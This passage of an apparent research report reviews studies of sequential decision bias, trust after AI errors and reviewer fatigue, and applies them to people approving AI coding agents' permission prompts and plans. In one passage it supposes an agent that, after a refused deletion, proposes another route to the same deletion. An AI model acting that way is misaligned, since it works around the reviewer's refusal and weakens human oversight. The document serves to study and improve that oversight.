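For umpires, and less certainly for judges, a yes in the most recent decision affected the next decision more than an earlier yes did. This fits the gambler's fallacy but not a quota. The loan officers don't show that pattern. Their decisions look more like those of someone aiming to approve about four files in six, and the researchers had told them that roughly two-thirds of the loans were good. Chen and colleagues reply that officers with a target should have kept to it most closely when their pay depended on accuracy, which is when they alternated least. Officers with moderate approval rates also depart from the umpires' pattern, but the difference is small and could easily be due to chance.

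A wish to seem fair doesn't explain the loan results well either, because nobody outside the experiment saw the order of an officer's decisions. Umpires alternated more after correct calls (1.8 points) than after mistaken ones (0.7 points), so they probably weren't alternating to make up for bad calls.

Contrast is harder to rule out. If it were the cause, a very strong case should hurt the next applicant's chances more than a case that barely succeeded. Among judges and loan officers, the previous verdict predicted the next one, but the measured quality of the previous case did not reliably do so. However, the measures of quality are rough, and Chen and colleagues concede that verdicts alone can't separate the two explanations. Either would produce much the same pattern in a log of approvals.

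Laboratory work supports the idea that people expect alternation. In 2025, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman reported experiments in which people watched sequences of coloured balls and predicted the next one. The gambler's fallacy was clear when people had to name a colour, but not when they gave probabilities for truly random sequences. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Replication Report* and found the fallacy in both kinds of prediction, growing with the length of the streak. Unlike a judge or a reviewer of commands, the participants had no evidence about the next item to weigh against their expectation.

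### Juries and inspectors who repeat themselves

The economists Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson found the opposite pattern at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. As they explain in Microeconomic Insights' *Jury verdicts*, a single jury there heard an average of 42 trials in a row over a few days. They collected more than 27,000 verdicts that over 900 juries reached between 1751 and 1808. Juries convicted 69% of defendants whose trial followed a conviction and 59% of those whose trial followed an acquittal.

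Some of that gap could reflect differences between harsh and lenient juries, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimated the effect with and without jury fixed effects. A guilty verdict raised the chance of another by 14.1% without them and by 6.7% with them, or roughly 9 and 4 percentage points at the average conviction rate of 63%. The first method overestimates the effect and the second underestimates it, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Even the lower bound is positive, so the statistical problems common in this kind of study can't easily explain the result.

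The order of the trials doesn't seem to explain the effect either. Bindler and Hjalmarsson compared the real sequences with simulated random ones and found that, for most juries, cases came in no particular order by type of offence, defendant's sex or whether the crime carried the death penalty. They suggest that juries were trying to be consistent, an example of assimilation. The effect came mainly from the most recent trial and from pairs of similar cases. A lasting change in a jury's mood would have affected more trials, although a shocking case could still have influenced the next verdict.

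Food-safety inspectors also record more violations when they found more at the previous business. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same business on different dates. Each violation found at the previous business raised the number recorded at the next by about 1.5%. Inspectors recorded 8% more violations after visiting a business that had clearly got worse since its last inspection, but there was no detectable change after one that had clearly improved.

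An inspector going through a strict month would also find many violations at one business and many at the next, without the first visit influencing the second. Such periods would not easily explain the lopsided result, however, because a lenient period should show up after improvements just as a strict one does after deteriorations. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the final version of the article, again reports a stronger effect after deterioration.

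Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but don't invent them. If so, an inspection that finds many violations improves the next one, because the inspector looks harder and catches violations they would otherwise have missed. The gambler's fallacy would have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who has just refused something would expect the next item to be fine.

It isn't clear why some people tend to alternate between approving and rejecting while others tend to repeat their last decision. Similarity between cases doesn't explain it, because it strengthened alternation among asylum judges and repetition among juries. Deciding in a group doesn't fully explain it either, because the inspectors repeated their decisions even though they worked alone. Repetition may be more likely when rejecting something depends on searching for a problem, since finding one is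 a reason to keep searching, whereas an umpire can't search harder for a strike. If this guess is right, reviewers of agents' actions would be more like inspectors, at least when the danger lies in the details of a long command or a large set of changes.

### How many decisions about AI agents could this change?

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the share of decisions that negative autocorrelation reverses. Call the overall approval rate a, and assume that it would be the same without the bias. After a rejection, people approve too often, by −βa, and a share 1−a of all decisions follow a rejection. After an approval, they approve too rarely, by −β(1−a), and a share a of all decisions follow an approval. Multiplying each error by how often it arises and adding the two gives:

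share of decisions reversed = −2βa(1−a)

With the asylum judges' β of −0.033, the formula gives about 1.7% at an approval rate of 50%. At 97%, the rate at which Claude Code users approve permission prompts, it gives 0.2%, or about two prompts in every thousand. The person approves one of these only because they have just refused something, and refuses the other only because they have just approved something.

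Even 0.2% is slightly more than is possible. At a 97% approval rate, a β of −0.033 would mean that people approved 100.2% of the prompts that came after a refusal. The most negative possible β is −(1−a)/a, here about −0.031, which describes someone who never refuses twice in a row. A tendency to approve more often after a refusal can therefore reverse at most 2(1−a)² of decisions, which is 0.18%, or about one in 550.

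The true figure is probably even lower, because judges who granted or denied nearly everything hardly alternated, and people who approve 97% of prompts are more like those judges than the moderate ones behind the 3.3-point estimate. However, a developer who mainly wants the agent to finish is much like a loan officer paid for every approval, and loan officers alternated most under that pay scheme.

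Using a β from another profession assumes that it carries over, which is more reasonable for some queues than for others. The loan experiment most closely resembles a shared business queue, where one employee approves refunds, payments or outgoing messages that agents have prepared for unrelated customers. The items are independent, each takes a few minutes to review, and the employee may know roughly how many are usually fine.

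Asylum hearings are slower and depend more on judgement, so they are a better guide to reviewing an agent's plans or finished code. Claude Code users approve about 61% of plans, and at that rate the formula gives 1.6%, eight times the figure for permission prompts. This makes alternation a more plausible problem when people review plans than when they approve commands. However, a developer who rejects a plan usually sees a revised version next, and approving that version because it is better is not a bias.

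Command prompts in a single coding session are more like pitches, because the decisions are quick and many are obvious. The agent also reacts to the last decision, as a pitcher reacts to the last call. If the developer refuses a deletion, the agent may propose a safer command, which deserves approval, or another route to the same deletion, which doesn't. A reviewer who judged each command on its merits would seem to be alternating in the first case and repeating themselves in the second. Chen and colleagues could separate the umpire's reaction from the pitcher's because they knew where every pitch had gone. A log of approvals doesn't allow this unless someone has worked out which commands were dangerous.

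The agent's reaction to a refusal also affects how much harm alternation could do. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and the person refuses 30. If the dangerous prompts are scattered at random, only about 0.3 of them on average will come right after a refusal, so a habit of approving whatever follows a refusal would rarely let one through. If the agent tends to try again after a refusal, many more dangerous prompts will follow refusals.

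If reviewers instead behaved like the Old Bailey juries, β would be positive. A value between 0.04 and 0.09 would raise the refusal rate just after a refusal from 3% to between 7% and 12%. Reviewers would then be most alert when an agent was trying again after a refusal, but they would also refuse some actions needlessly.

### After a long run of approvals

The gambler's fallacy predicts that a developer who has approved forty prompts in a row might feel that a bad one is due, look harder at the next, and be more likely to refuse it. Habituation predicts fewer refusals, because a developer who has seen the same dialog box forty times barely notices it.

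Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. This suggests habituation, but it isn't conclusive because the early and late testers were different people. If the testers increasingly felt that a bad command was due, something else apparently outweighed that expectation. In other settings, habituation and this expectation could cancel out, so a flat refusal rate wouldn't show that both were absent.

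The gambler's fallacy and habituation differ in how a refusal should affect later decisions. A refusal ends a streak of approvals but doesn't reduce the number of prompts the person has already seen. Suppose two developers have each answered 40 prompts and refused one, the first at prompt 5 and the second at prompt 38. Under the gambler's fallacy, the first developer should be more likely to refuse prompt 41 because they have gone longer without a refusal. If habituation depends only on the number of prompts seen, the two should be equally likely to refuse it.

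Comparing decisions made after a refusal with those made after an approval takes a lot of data when refusals are rare. If people approve 97% of prompts, it takes about 1,100 refusals, or about 37,000 prompts, to estimate the approval rate right after a refusal to within one percentage point.

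## Does it matter whether an AI's mistakes come early or late?

The timing of an AI's mistakes often matters, although it shouldn't if the AI is equally reliable throughout. In several experiments, early mistakes did lasting damage to people's trust in the AI, while in others people trusted it least after a mistake at the very end. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things at different times.

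A judge learns little about one asylum applicant from the previous one, but an agent's actions all come from the same model, and often from the same interpretation of its instructions. If an agent has just tried to delete a colleague's branch because it misunderstood "old branches", its next command may rest on the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who becomes warier after a bad action is therefore not necessarily biased. To tell whether they have become too wary or not wary enough, we need a standard for how wary they should be.

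### How much should one mistake count?

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief after new evidence. For outcomes that are simply good or bad, it takes an easy form called the Beta-Binomial model, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use as their benchmark. The model treats a reviewer's starting belief as a record of imagined past actions, of which a were bad and b were good. The reviewer then adds the real ones:

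estimated error rate = (a + bad actions seen) / (a + b + all actions seen)

Suppose a reviewer expects 5% of an agent's actions to be bad, as confidently as if they had already seen 20 actions, one of them bad (a = 1, b = 19). After the agent takes 20 good actions, the reviewer's estimate falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. If the next action is bad, the estimate rises to 2/41, or about 4.9%, which reverses nearly all of the drop from the 20 good actions.

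Now suppose the bad action comes first. The estimate rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the 20 good actions then bring it down to 2/41, as before. The order doesn't affect the final estimate because the formula uses only the numbers of good and bad actions.

The early mistake causes a bigger jump, 4.5 percentage points rather than 2.4, because the reviewer has less experience to weigh it against. A sharp reaction to an early mistake is therefore a sign of bias only if people who have seen the same outcomes in a different order still disagree at the end. Psychologists call it primacy when early evidence gets too much weight, and recency when the latest evidence does. The table shows where three reviewers would end up after the same 21 actions.

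| How the reviewer learns | Final estimate if the mistake came first | Final estimate if it came last |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the Beta-Binomial model | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Moves only half as far each time | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Always moves 5% of the way towards the latest outcome | 3.5% | 6.7% |

The half-speed reviewer shows slight primacy, because their later steps are too small to bring the first outcome down to its proper weight. The reviewer with the fixed step shows recency, because each new action reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%.

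That kind of forgetting is sensible if the agent or its task changes. An agent's earlier actions are a poorer guide to its later ones after it gets an update, loses track of a long conversation, or moves from a test database to the real one. If it has cleared up the misunderstanding behind an early mistake, the reviewer should discount that mistake. A record on one kind of action may also be a poor guide to another kind. A reviewer who has watched 20 good test runs might reasonably still put the risk that the agent's first deletion is a mistake near 5%.

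The estimate also affects how the reviewer should treat the next prompt. In the example, a mistake after 20 good actions doubles the odds that the next action is bad, from 1:39 to 2:39. In signal detection theory, doubling the odds lowers the best decision threshold by ln 2 / d′, if both kinds of error remain as harmful as before. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 whose threshold suited the old odds, the threshold should fall by just over a third of a standard deviation after the mistake. This would raise a catch rate of 60% to about 73% and a false rejection rate of 5% to about 10%. An analyst looking at a log of these decisions could easily mistake this sensible caution for a habit of repeating the last verdict.

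### First impressions

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) provides the cleanest evidence of primacy. They showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier that got 19 right and 21 wrong. Everyone reviewed the same pictures, but some saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year.

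At the end, participants estimated the classifier's accuracy. Experts who saw the correct labels first gave higher estimates than those who saw the wrong ones first (p < 0.001). Novices overestimated the accuracy in either order, probably because they couldn't recognise the mistakes.

The experts who saw the classifier improve gave lower estimates of its accuracy than those who saw it get worse. If the experts had thought it was changing and reported how accurate it seemed by the end, those who saw it improve should have given higher estimates, so a belief that it was changing doesn't explain their answers. Of the 27 experts who saw the wrong labels first, only eight said their trust rose as the labels got better. Eleven expressed strong distrust, and five said their trust had fallen. One wrote, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response."

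These participants had to spot the wrong labels themselves, which may have helped the bad impression last. An expert who already distrusts a classifier may take a doubtful label for another mistake and count it as further evidence against the classifier. The reverse could happen after a good start. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another experiment by Nourani's group found that people who saw a system's strengths early relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underrated it.

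*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect over several days. The researchers asked 201 people to find suitable housing on a website in three sessions, two days apart, with two searches per session. An assistant would suggest a house on request. Its advice was either always right (a good session) or always wrong (a bad one) within a session, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight possible sequences. Among people who got one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). Among people who got two, the order made no significant difference.

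Tolmeijer and colleagues take the first result as evidence that first impressions matter, but the comparison isn't a fair test of primacy. They averaged the trust ratings from all three sessions, and a good first session affects all three ratings while a good last session affects only one. Someone who follows the Beta-Binomial model, starting with one imagined success and one imagined failure, would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 75%, 50% and 37.5% after the three sessions if the good one came first, an average of 54%. If it came last, the estimates would be 25%, 17% and 37.5%, an average of 26%. The averages differ widely even though this person has no bias and finishes with the same estimate in both cases.

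How people used the assistant's suggestions is more reassuring. In the last session, some people got bad advice after two sessions of good advice. They submitted the wrong house in about 4 of the 37 searches in which they opened the suggestion, compared with about 2 of 15 for people who had only ever received bad advice. These numbers are small, but they show no sign that two good sessions made people careless. Anyone could check a suggested house against the requirements, so they didn't have to rely on the assistant's record.

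### One mistake, at the start or at the end

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the position of a single mistake. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each saw a classifier judge 14 images. Most saw it raise one false alarm, on the first image, the last or a random one, while a control group saw no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

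Average trust was nearly the same whether the mistake came first (3.11) or last (3.01). Severity mattered more. Trust was 2.72 after a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild one. Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors do the most harm, especially in the military setting. But the significant comparisons they list are between a severe late mistake and either a mild mistake or none. They list none between early and late mistakes of the same severity, so the experiment is better evidence about severity than about recency.

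People who saw the AI misjudge the last image gave their rating immediately afterwards, while those who saw an early mistake had since watched 13 correct judgements. The dip might have disappeared after a few more images. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found such a recovery when 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late mistakes but soon recovered. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early mistakes, and it also recovered.

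Under the Beta-Binomial model, an early mistake should cause a larger reaction than a late one, and later successes should wear that reaction down. A lasting effect would be harder to justify, but *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports one. In its two experiments, a substantial early error persistently reduced people's reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. Timing no longer made a significant difference when people had more control over how to use the predictions.

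People's trust ratings don't always match their behaviour. In an experiment described on the Berlin University Alliance's website, people rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early mistake than after a late one, but how closely they followed its advice did not differ significantly. In these studies, late mistakes tend to lower trust ratings more when researchers ask about trust at the end, while early mistakes affect behaviour at least as much as late ones. Approving an action is a behaviour, so the behavioural results are probably the better guide to how people approve an AI's actions.

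The severity of earlier mistakes may matter as well as their timing. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an experiment with a robot, trust fell more sharply when a severe failure followed a mild one than when it followed another severe one. The proposed explanation is that a mild failure leads people to expect nothing worse. Another possible explanation is that people who have just seen a severe failure have less trust left to lose.

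### People tend to learn too slowly

Biswas and colleagues measured people's beliefs after every outcome, so each change in belief can be compared with the size it should have been. They gave 240 people ten trials on each of three tasks, in random order. A simulated AI assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and said how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

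Before each task, Biswas and colleagues also asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and if it were wrong. The answers show how firmly someone holds their starting view, which is the quantity a + b in the formula. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only by about 52% of the Bayesian step. Noise in the answers to the hypothetical questions would also lower this figure, so some of the shortfall may be an artefact. As the table above shows, learning at half speed needn't create much of an order effect. The AI's mistakes came at random points, and Biswas and colleagues didn't compare early ones with late ones.

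If people update their beliefs about half as much as they should on average, it could be that everyone updates half as much as they should, or that people often don't update at all and otherwise update about the right amount. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) proposes measuring these separately. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who ignores a mistake entirely needs a different remedy from one who takes it too lightly.

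People also carried some of their belief in the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. When that belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it started about 3 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and participants couldn't know that its skill at one was unrelated to its skill at another. Still, the carry-over suggests that a series of successful test runs could make a developer less cautious about the same agent's first deletion.

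In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. To measure reliance, the study then had them bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who cared only about the expected payoff and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Four extra mistakes lowered the average bid by 6 cents rather than the predicted 20. This looks like under-reaction, although participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they would do as well as the person in the demonstration.

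The same experiment could provide some evidence about timing. The mistakes fell on either the easiest or the hardest diagrams, and participants saw the diagrams in either rising or falling order of difficulty, so whether the mistakes came early or late was random. Anthis and colleagues don't report whether timing affected the bids, but they have published the data, so someone could check.

### From trust to decisions

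Changes in trust only matter for oversight if they change what people accept. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients, 30 problems each, with advice from a simulated AI. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (These figures cover cases where the doctor had at first disagreed with the AI.)

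A moving decision threshold would produce this pattern, but trust levels were not randomly assigned. A doctor who trusts the AI may also be less sure of their own diagnosis, and accept more wrong advice for that reason. In experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, showing reasons against the AI's advice when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

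A single bad experience can also affect the next decision. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports exploratory analyses in which people's trust generally grew as they watched a system perform well. When relying on the system made their answer worse, their trust dropped on the next task, and they then made more errors themselves.

However, a raw comparison like this can exaggerate the effect of the most recent mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise. After the AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of, they revised their belief on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Adjusting for differences between people, rounds and current beliefs reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Most of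 the raw gap apparently came from circumstances in which people rarely revise anyway.

### How far this applies to approving actions

Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far findings about conventional algorithms extend to modern AI tools, which take open-ended requests and work on whole documents and codebases. Allowing or refusing an action also differs from taking advice. In most of these experiments, people could easily give their own answer instead of following the advice. A developer who refuses an agent's action may have to do the work by hand, so they may keep approving actions even after losing some trust in the agent.

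Developers also get less feedback than Biswas and colleagues' participants, who saw the right answer after every trial. A developer who refuses a command never finds out whether it would have been harmless. If an early mistake makes the developer refuse more often, they get fewer chances to see the agent do well, and the bad impression could last longer than it did in the experiments. Conversely, when the harm from an approved action takes days to appear, the developer counts the action as a good one until then.

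Anthropic's testers may have grown more willing to approve partly because nothing they approved caused trouble. Under the Beta-Binomial model, the reviewer who starts with a 5% risk estimate should lower it to 1/70, or 1.4%, after 50 harmless actions, and should then need more evidence before refusing. The lower estimate wouldn't justify approving a command that is clearly dangerous as written, but it could lead someone to stop reading closely enough to notice the danger.

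An agent's record should matter most when the prompt reveals little. Doubling the odds of a bad action should move the reviewer's threshold by ln 2 / d′ standard deviations. That is about 0.4 when d′ is 1.9, but about 1.4 when the prompt shows only `python3 setup.py` and d′ is 0.5. In the second case, the reviewer must rely mostly on the agent's past behavior, so any mistake in weighing early and late errors will have a larger effect on what they approve.

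## Do reviewers get worse the longer they work?

Reviewers often become faster and more reluctant to reject as a session goes on. But in the two largest field studies, they lost little or none of their ability to tell bad items from good ones over an hour or two. The evidence that making many decisions makes later ones worse is weaker than its reputation suggests, and the most famous example, a study of Israeli parole judges, has serious problems.

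### Tired, inattentive or harder to convince?

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones. In the usual account, hard thinking takes more effort as the day goes on, so people fall back on the easiest option. The easiest option depends on the job. A parole judge can refuse a request and leave things as they are, so fatigue should lead to more refusals. A developer who wants an agent to finish its work will find approving easier, so fatigue should lead the developer to refuse fewer actions, both dangerous and safe.

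The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare targets as they spend longer on a task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also got worse after half an hour. Psychologists have attributed the decline both to mental overload and to having too little to occupy the mind.

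A reviewer can also miss more problems by demanding more evidence before rejecting an action, even without being tired or inattentive. The table shows what each explanation predicts will happen as a session goes on.

| Explanation | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue, if approving is easier | Falls | Falls | Could go either way |
| Decision fatigue, if rejecting is easier | Rises | Rises | Could go either way |
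| Vigilance decrement from lost sensitivity | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Slower |
| Higher decision threshold | Falls | Falls | Unchanged, or faster if the reviewer also searches less |

A falling catch rate is consistent with three of these four rows, so it does little to distinguish them without the false rejection rate. Even with both rates, we can't distinguish fatigue that makes people approve more often from a higher threshold.

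### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges on Israeli parole boards made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 requests a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and lunch. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

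Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges defaulted to refusing after making many decisions. Refusals took less time than grants (5.2 minutes against 7.4), and their written verdicts were about half as long. When the statistical model included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases mattered, but this is weak evidence because the two rose together so closely.

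The conclusion depends on strong and weak cases being equally likely at every point in a session. Danziger and colleagues say that the order mostly depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges knew nothing about the next case when they chose to take a break. But people involved in the hearings, including a judge, told Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard in interviews that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't say whether it was still as large.

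Glöckner also argues that the effect is too big to be fatigue. A fall from 65% to 5% is an odds ratio of 35, or nearly two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the related laboratory effect, in which people supposedly have less self-control after using some of it up, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations among 2,142 people.

A judge who never tires could produce part of the pattern if they have a rough time limit for each session and avoid starting cases that look likely to overrun. In Glöckner's simulation, with five minutes left, there would still be time for 46% of the cases that would end in refusal, but only 12% of those that would end in a grant. Since 36% of all requests were granted, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be grants. The longer cases wait until after the break, which pushes the grant rate back up.

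This probably overstates the artefact. The 12% and 46% figures imply that case lengths vary by about two minutes around their averages, but Danziger and colleagues reported a standard deviation of about five. With that spread, about 27% of the cases that fit would be grants. The judge would also have to guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner's simulation didn't let judges foresee this, it produced a drop of only about 15%. Even that required him to remove the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and to make successive rulings slightly correlated. Case scheduling and time management may therefore explain much of the decline, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

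Later court studies, including an unpublished follow-up, found weaker effects. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) includes a study of 39,157 arraignments, the hearings at which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. That study found small and inconsistent effects.

Even a real decline in grants wouldn't show that the judges' decisions got worse, because nobody knows which requests deserved to succeed. The judges could have been too lenient after breaks and roughly correct before them.

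### Nurses on the telephone

A better test compares tired and fresh people who handle the same kind of case at the same time. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used data from Sweden's medical advice line, where nurses use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. This prevented them from trying many analyses and publishing the most striking one.

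The morning and afternoon shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, when morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. The phone system assigned both groups calls from the same pool in an essentially random order, and most nurses worked both shifts at different times. Andersson and colleagues predicted that the tired nurses would give higher ratings, to be on the safe side, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They tested the same predictions on calls just before and just after a break.

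None of the four tests supported decision fatigue. For each test, Andersson and colleagues report a Bayes factor of at least 22 in favor of no effect, meaning the data were at least 22 times more likely under that hypothesis than under the hypothesis of fatigue.

The Bayes factors are less decisive than they look, because the fatigue hypothesis allowed for absurdly large effects. Its prior treated a ten-point change as unremarkable on a scale that runs from 0 to 4. A prior that wide gives little probability to any small effect. If the prior had instead favoured effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect, the comparison of urgency ratings between shifts would go from 22 to 1 against fatigue to about 1.4 to 1 in favour, which is hardly evidence either way. Both tests around breaks would still favour no effect by more than 10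 to 1.

The estimates are more convincing. Tired nurses rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, with a 95% credible interval from almost zero to 0.10. Six extra hours of work therefore moved the average rating by at most about 0.15 points. This doesn't rule out a fall in accuracy, since the study had no record of how urgent the calls really were. The nurses also worked with decision-support software, which may have kept their ratings steady.

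In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning and 19.3% at around 6 in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think the likely reason is that different patients call at different hours, for example because local clinics have closed. A researcher who looked only at the time of day could easily attribute the rise to decision fatigue.

### The credit officers

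A study of bankers suggests the opposite, but it relies on time of day as a proxy for fatigue. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in one month. Each decision was on a request from a business to change the terms of a loan it was struggling to repay. Each officer handled an average of 46 requests a day, and 40% of all requests were approved.

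A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11:00. The chance was about 4 percentage points lower between noon and 14:00, returned to its morning level between 15:00 and 17:00, and was again nearly 4 points lower after 17:00. These figures account for the size of the loan, the borrower's credit rating and differences between officers.

Fatigue would produce a dip before lunch and another at the end of the day if refusing is the easy option. But the bank's records didn't show when officers started work or took breaks, so Baer and Schnall couldn't compare a tired officer with a fresh one at the same hour. Requests that arrive at midday may also differ in ways the bank doesn't record. Even if fatigue caused the whole dip, its effect would be 4 points, far smaller than the 60-point fall among the parole judges.

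Unlike the parole study, this one had outcomes to check. Baer and Schnall estimate that officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had kept to their early-morning standard, that about 32 more customers would have repaid as a result, and that the bank lost $509,023. The estimate assumes that approval itself made people more likely to repay. If officers approved customers who seemed reliable for reasons missing from the records, the true loss was smaller.

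### A million mammograms

The screening study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues comes closer to measuring what matters in an approval queue, because its data include both missed cancers and false alarms. In the study, 360 specialists at English breast-screening centres examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Recalling a woman for further tests corresponds to rejecting an agent's action. About 1% of the women had cancer, found at screening or through symptoms within the next three years.

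Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tracked how mammogram readers' decisions changed over a session, counting a new session whenever a reader had gone 20 minutes without entering a decision. Near the start of a session, readers recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. The rate fell to 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Neither the rate at which readers found cancers nor the share of all cancers they caught changed significantly.

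This study was observational, but it was unusually well protected against the problems in the parole research. As part of a randomised trial of reading order, pairs of readers went through many of the lists in opposite directions. Recall rates fell in both directions, so the women at the end of the list can't explain the decline. The decline also appeared when the analysis included only long sessions, so it wasn't caused by readers with low recall rates working for longer. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already found, among seven readers at one centre, higher recall in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

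"No significant change" in cancers found does not rule out a small loss. In the supplement, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that readers found 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women at the start of a session and 6.4 by the 200th case, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. If ten minutes without a decision counts as a break, the estimate instead rises slightly, from 6.8 to 7.0.

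By the main estimates, readers needlessly recalled about 40 of every 1,000 women at the start and 26 by the 200th woman. They spared about 14 healthy women per 1,000 further tests and may have missed up to one more cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, and in the usual sense it is. But if readers did miss an extra cancer, whether they got better depends on how many needless tests are worth accepting to find one cancer.

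A higher decision threshold would explain these results well. In sessions that began after at least eight hours without reading, the false rejection rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. If a reader started with a catch rate of 80% and raised only the threshold, the catch rate would fall to about 76%, a loss well within the study's uncertainty.

The vigilance decrement fits these results less well, because readers became faster rather than slower and raised fewer false alarms. Decision fatigue is harder to rule out. If clearing a woman is easier than recalling her, tired readers would recall fewer women, and rest would reverse the change. The recall rate did rise after rest, starting at about 5% after a night off and at 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. If this was fatigue, though, it did little measurable harm. In an approval queue that worked the same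 way, rest would also have a drawback, because reviewers would refuse more safe actions after a break, along with perhaps a few more dangerous ones.

### The Norwegian readers

Radiologists in Norway found slightly fewer cancers the longer they read without a break. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 150th case after a break, the catch rate fell from 88.6% to 85.9% and the false rejection rate from 5.2% to 4.1%. The median reading time dropped from 35 seconds to 23.

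These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8 at both points. By this measure, the radiologists could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, and they caught a smaller share of cancers only because their threshold for flagging a case rose by about 0.11 standard deviations. The catch rates are overestimates because Backmann and colleagues counted only cancers that at least one of each woman's two readers had flagged. This affects early and late cases alike, so comparing them is probably still fair.

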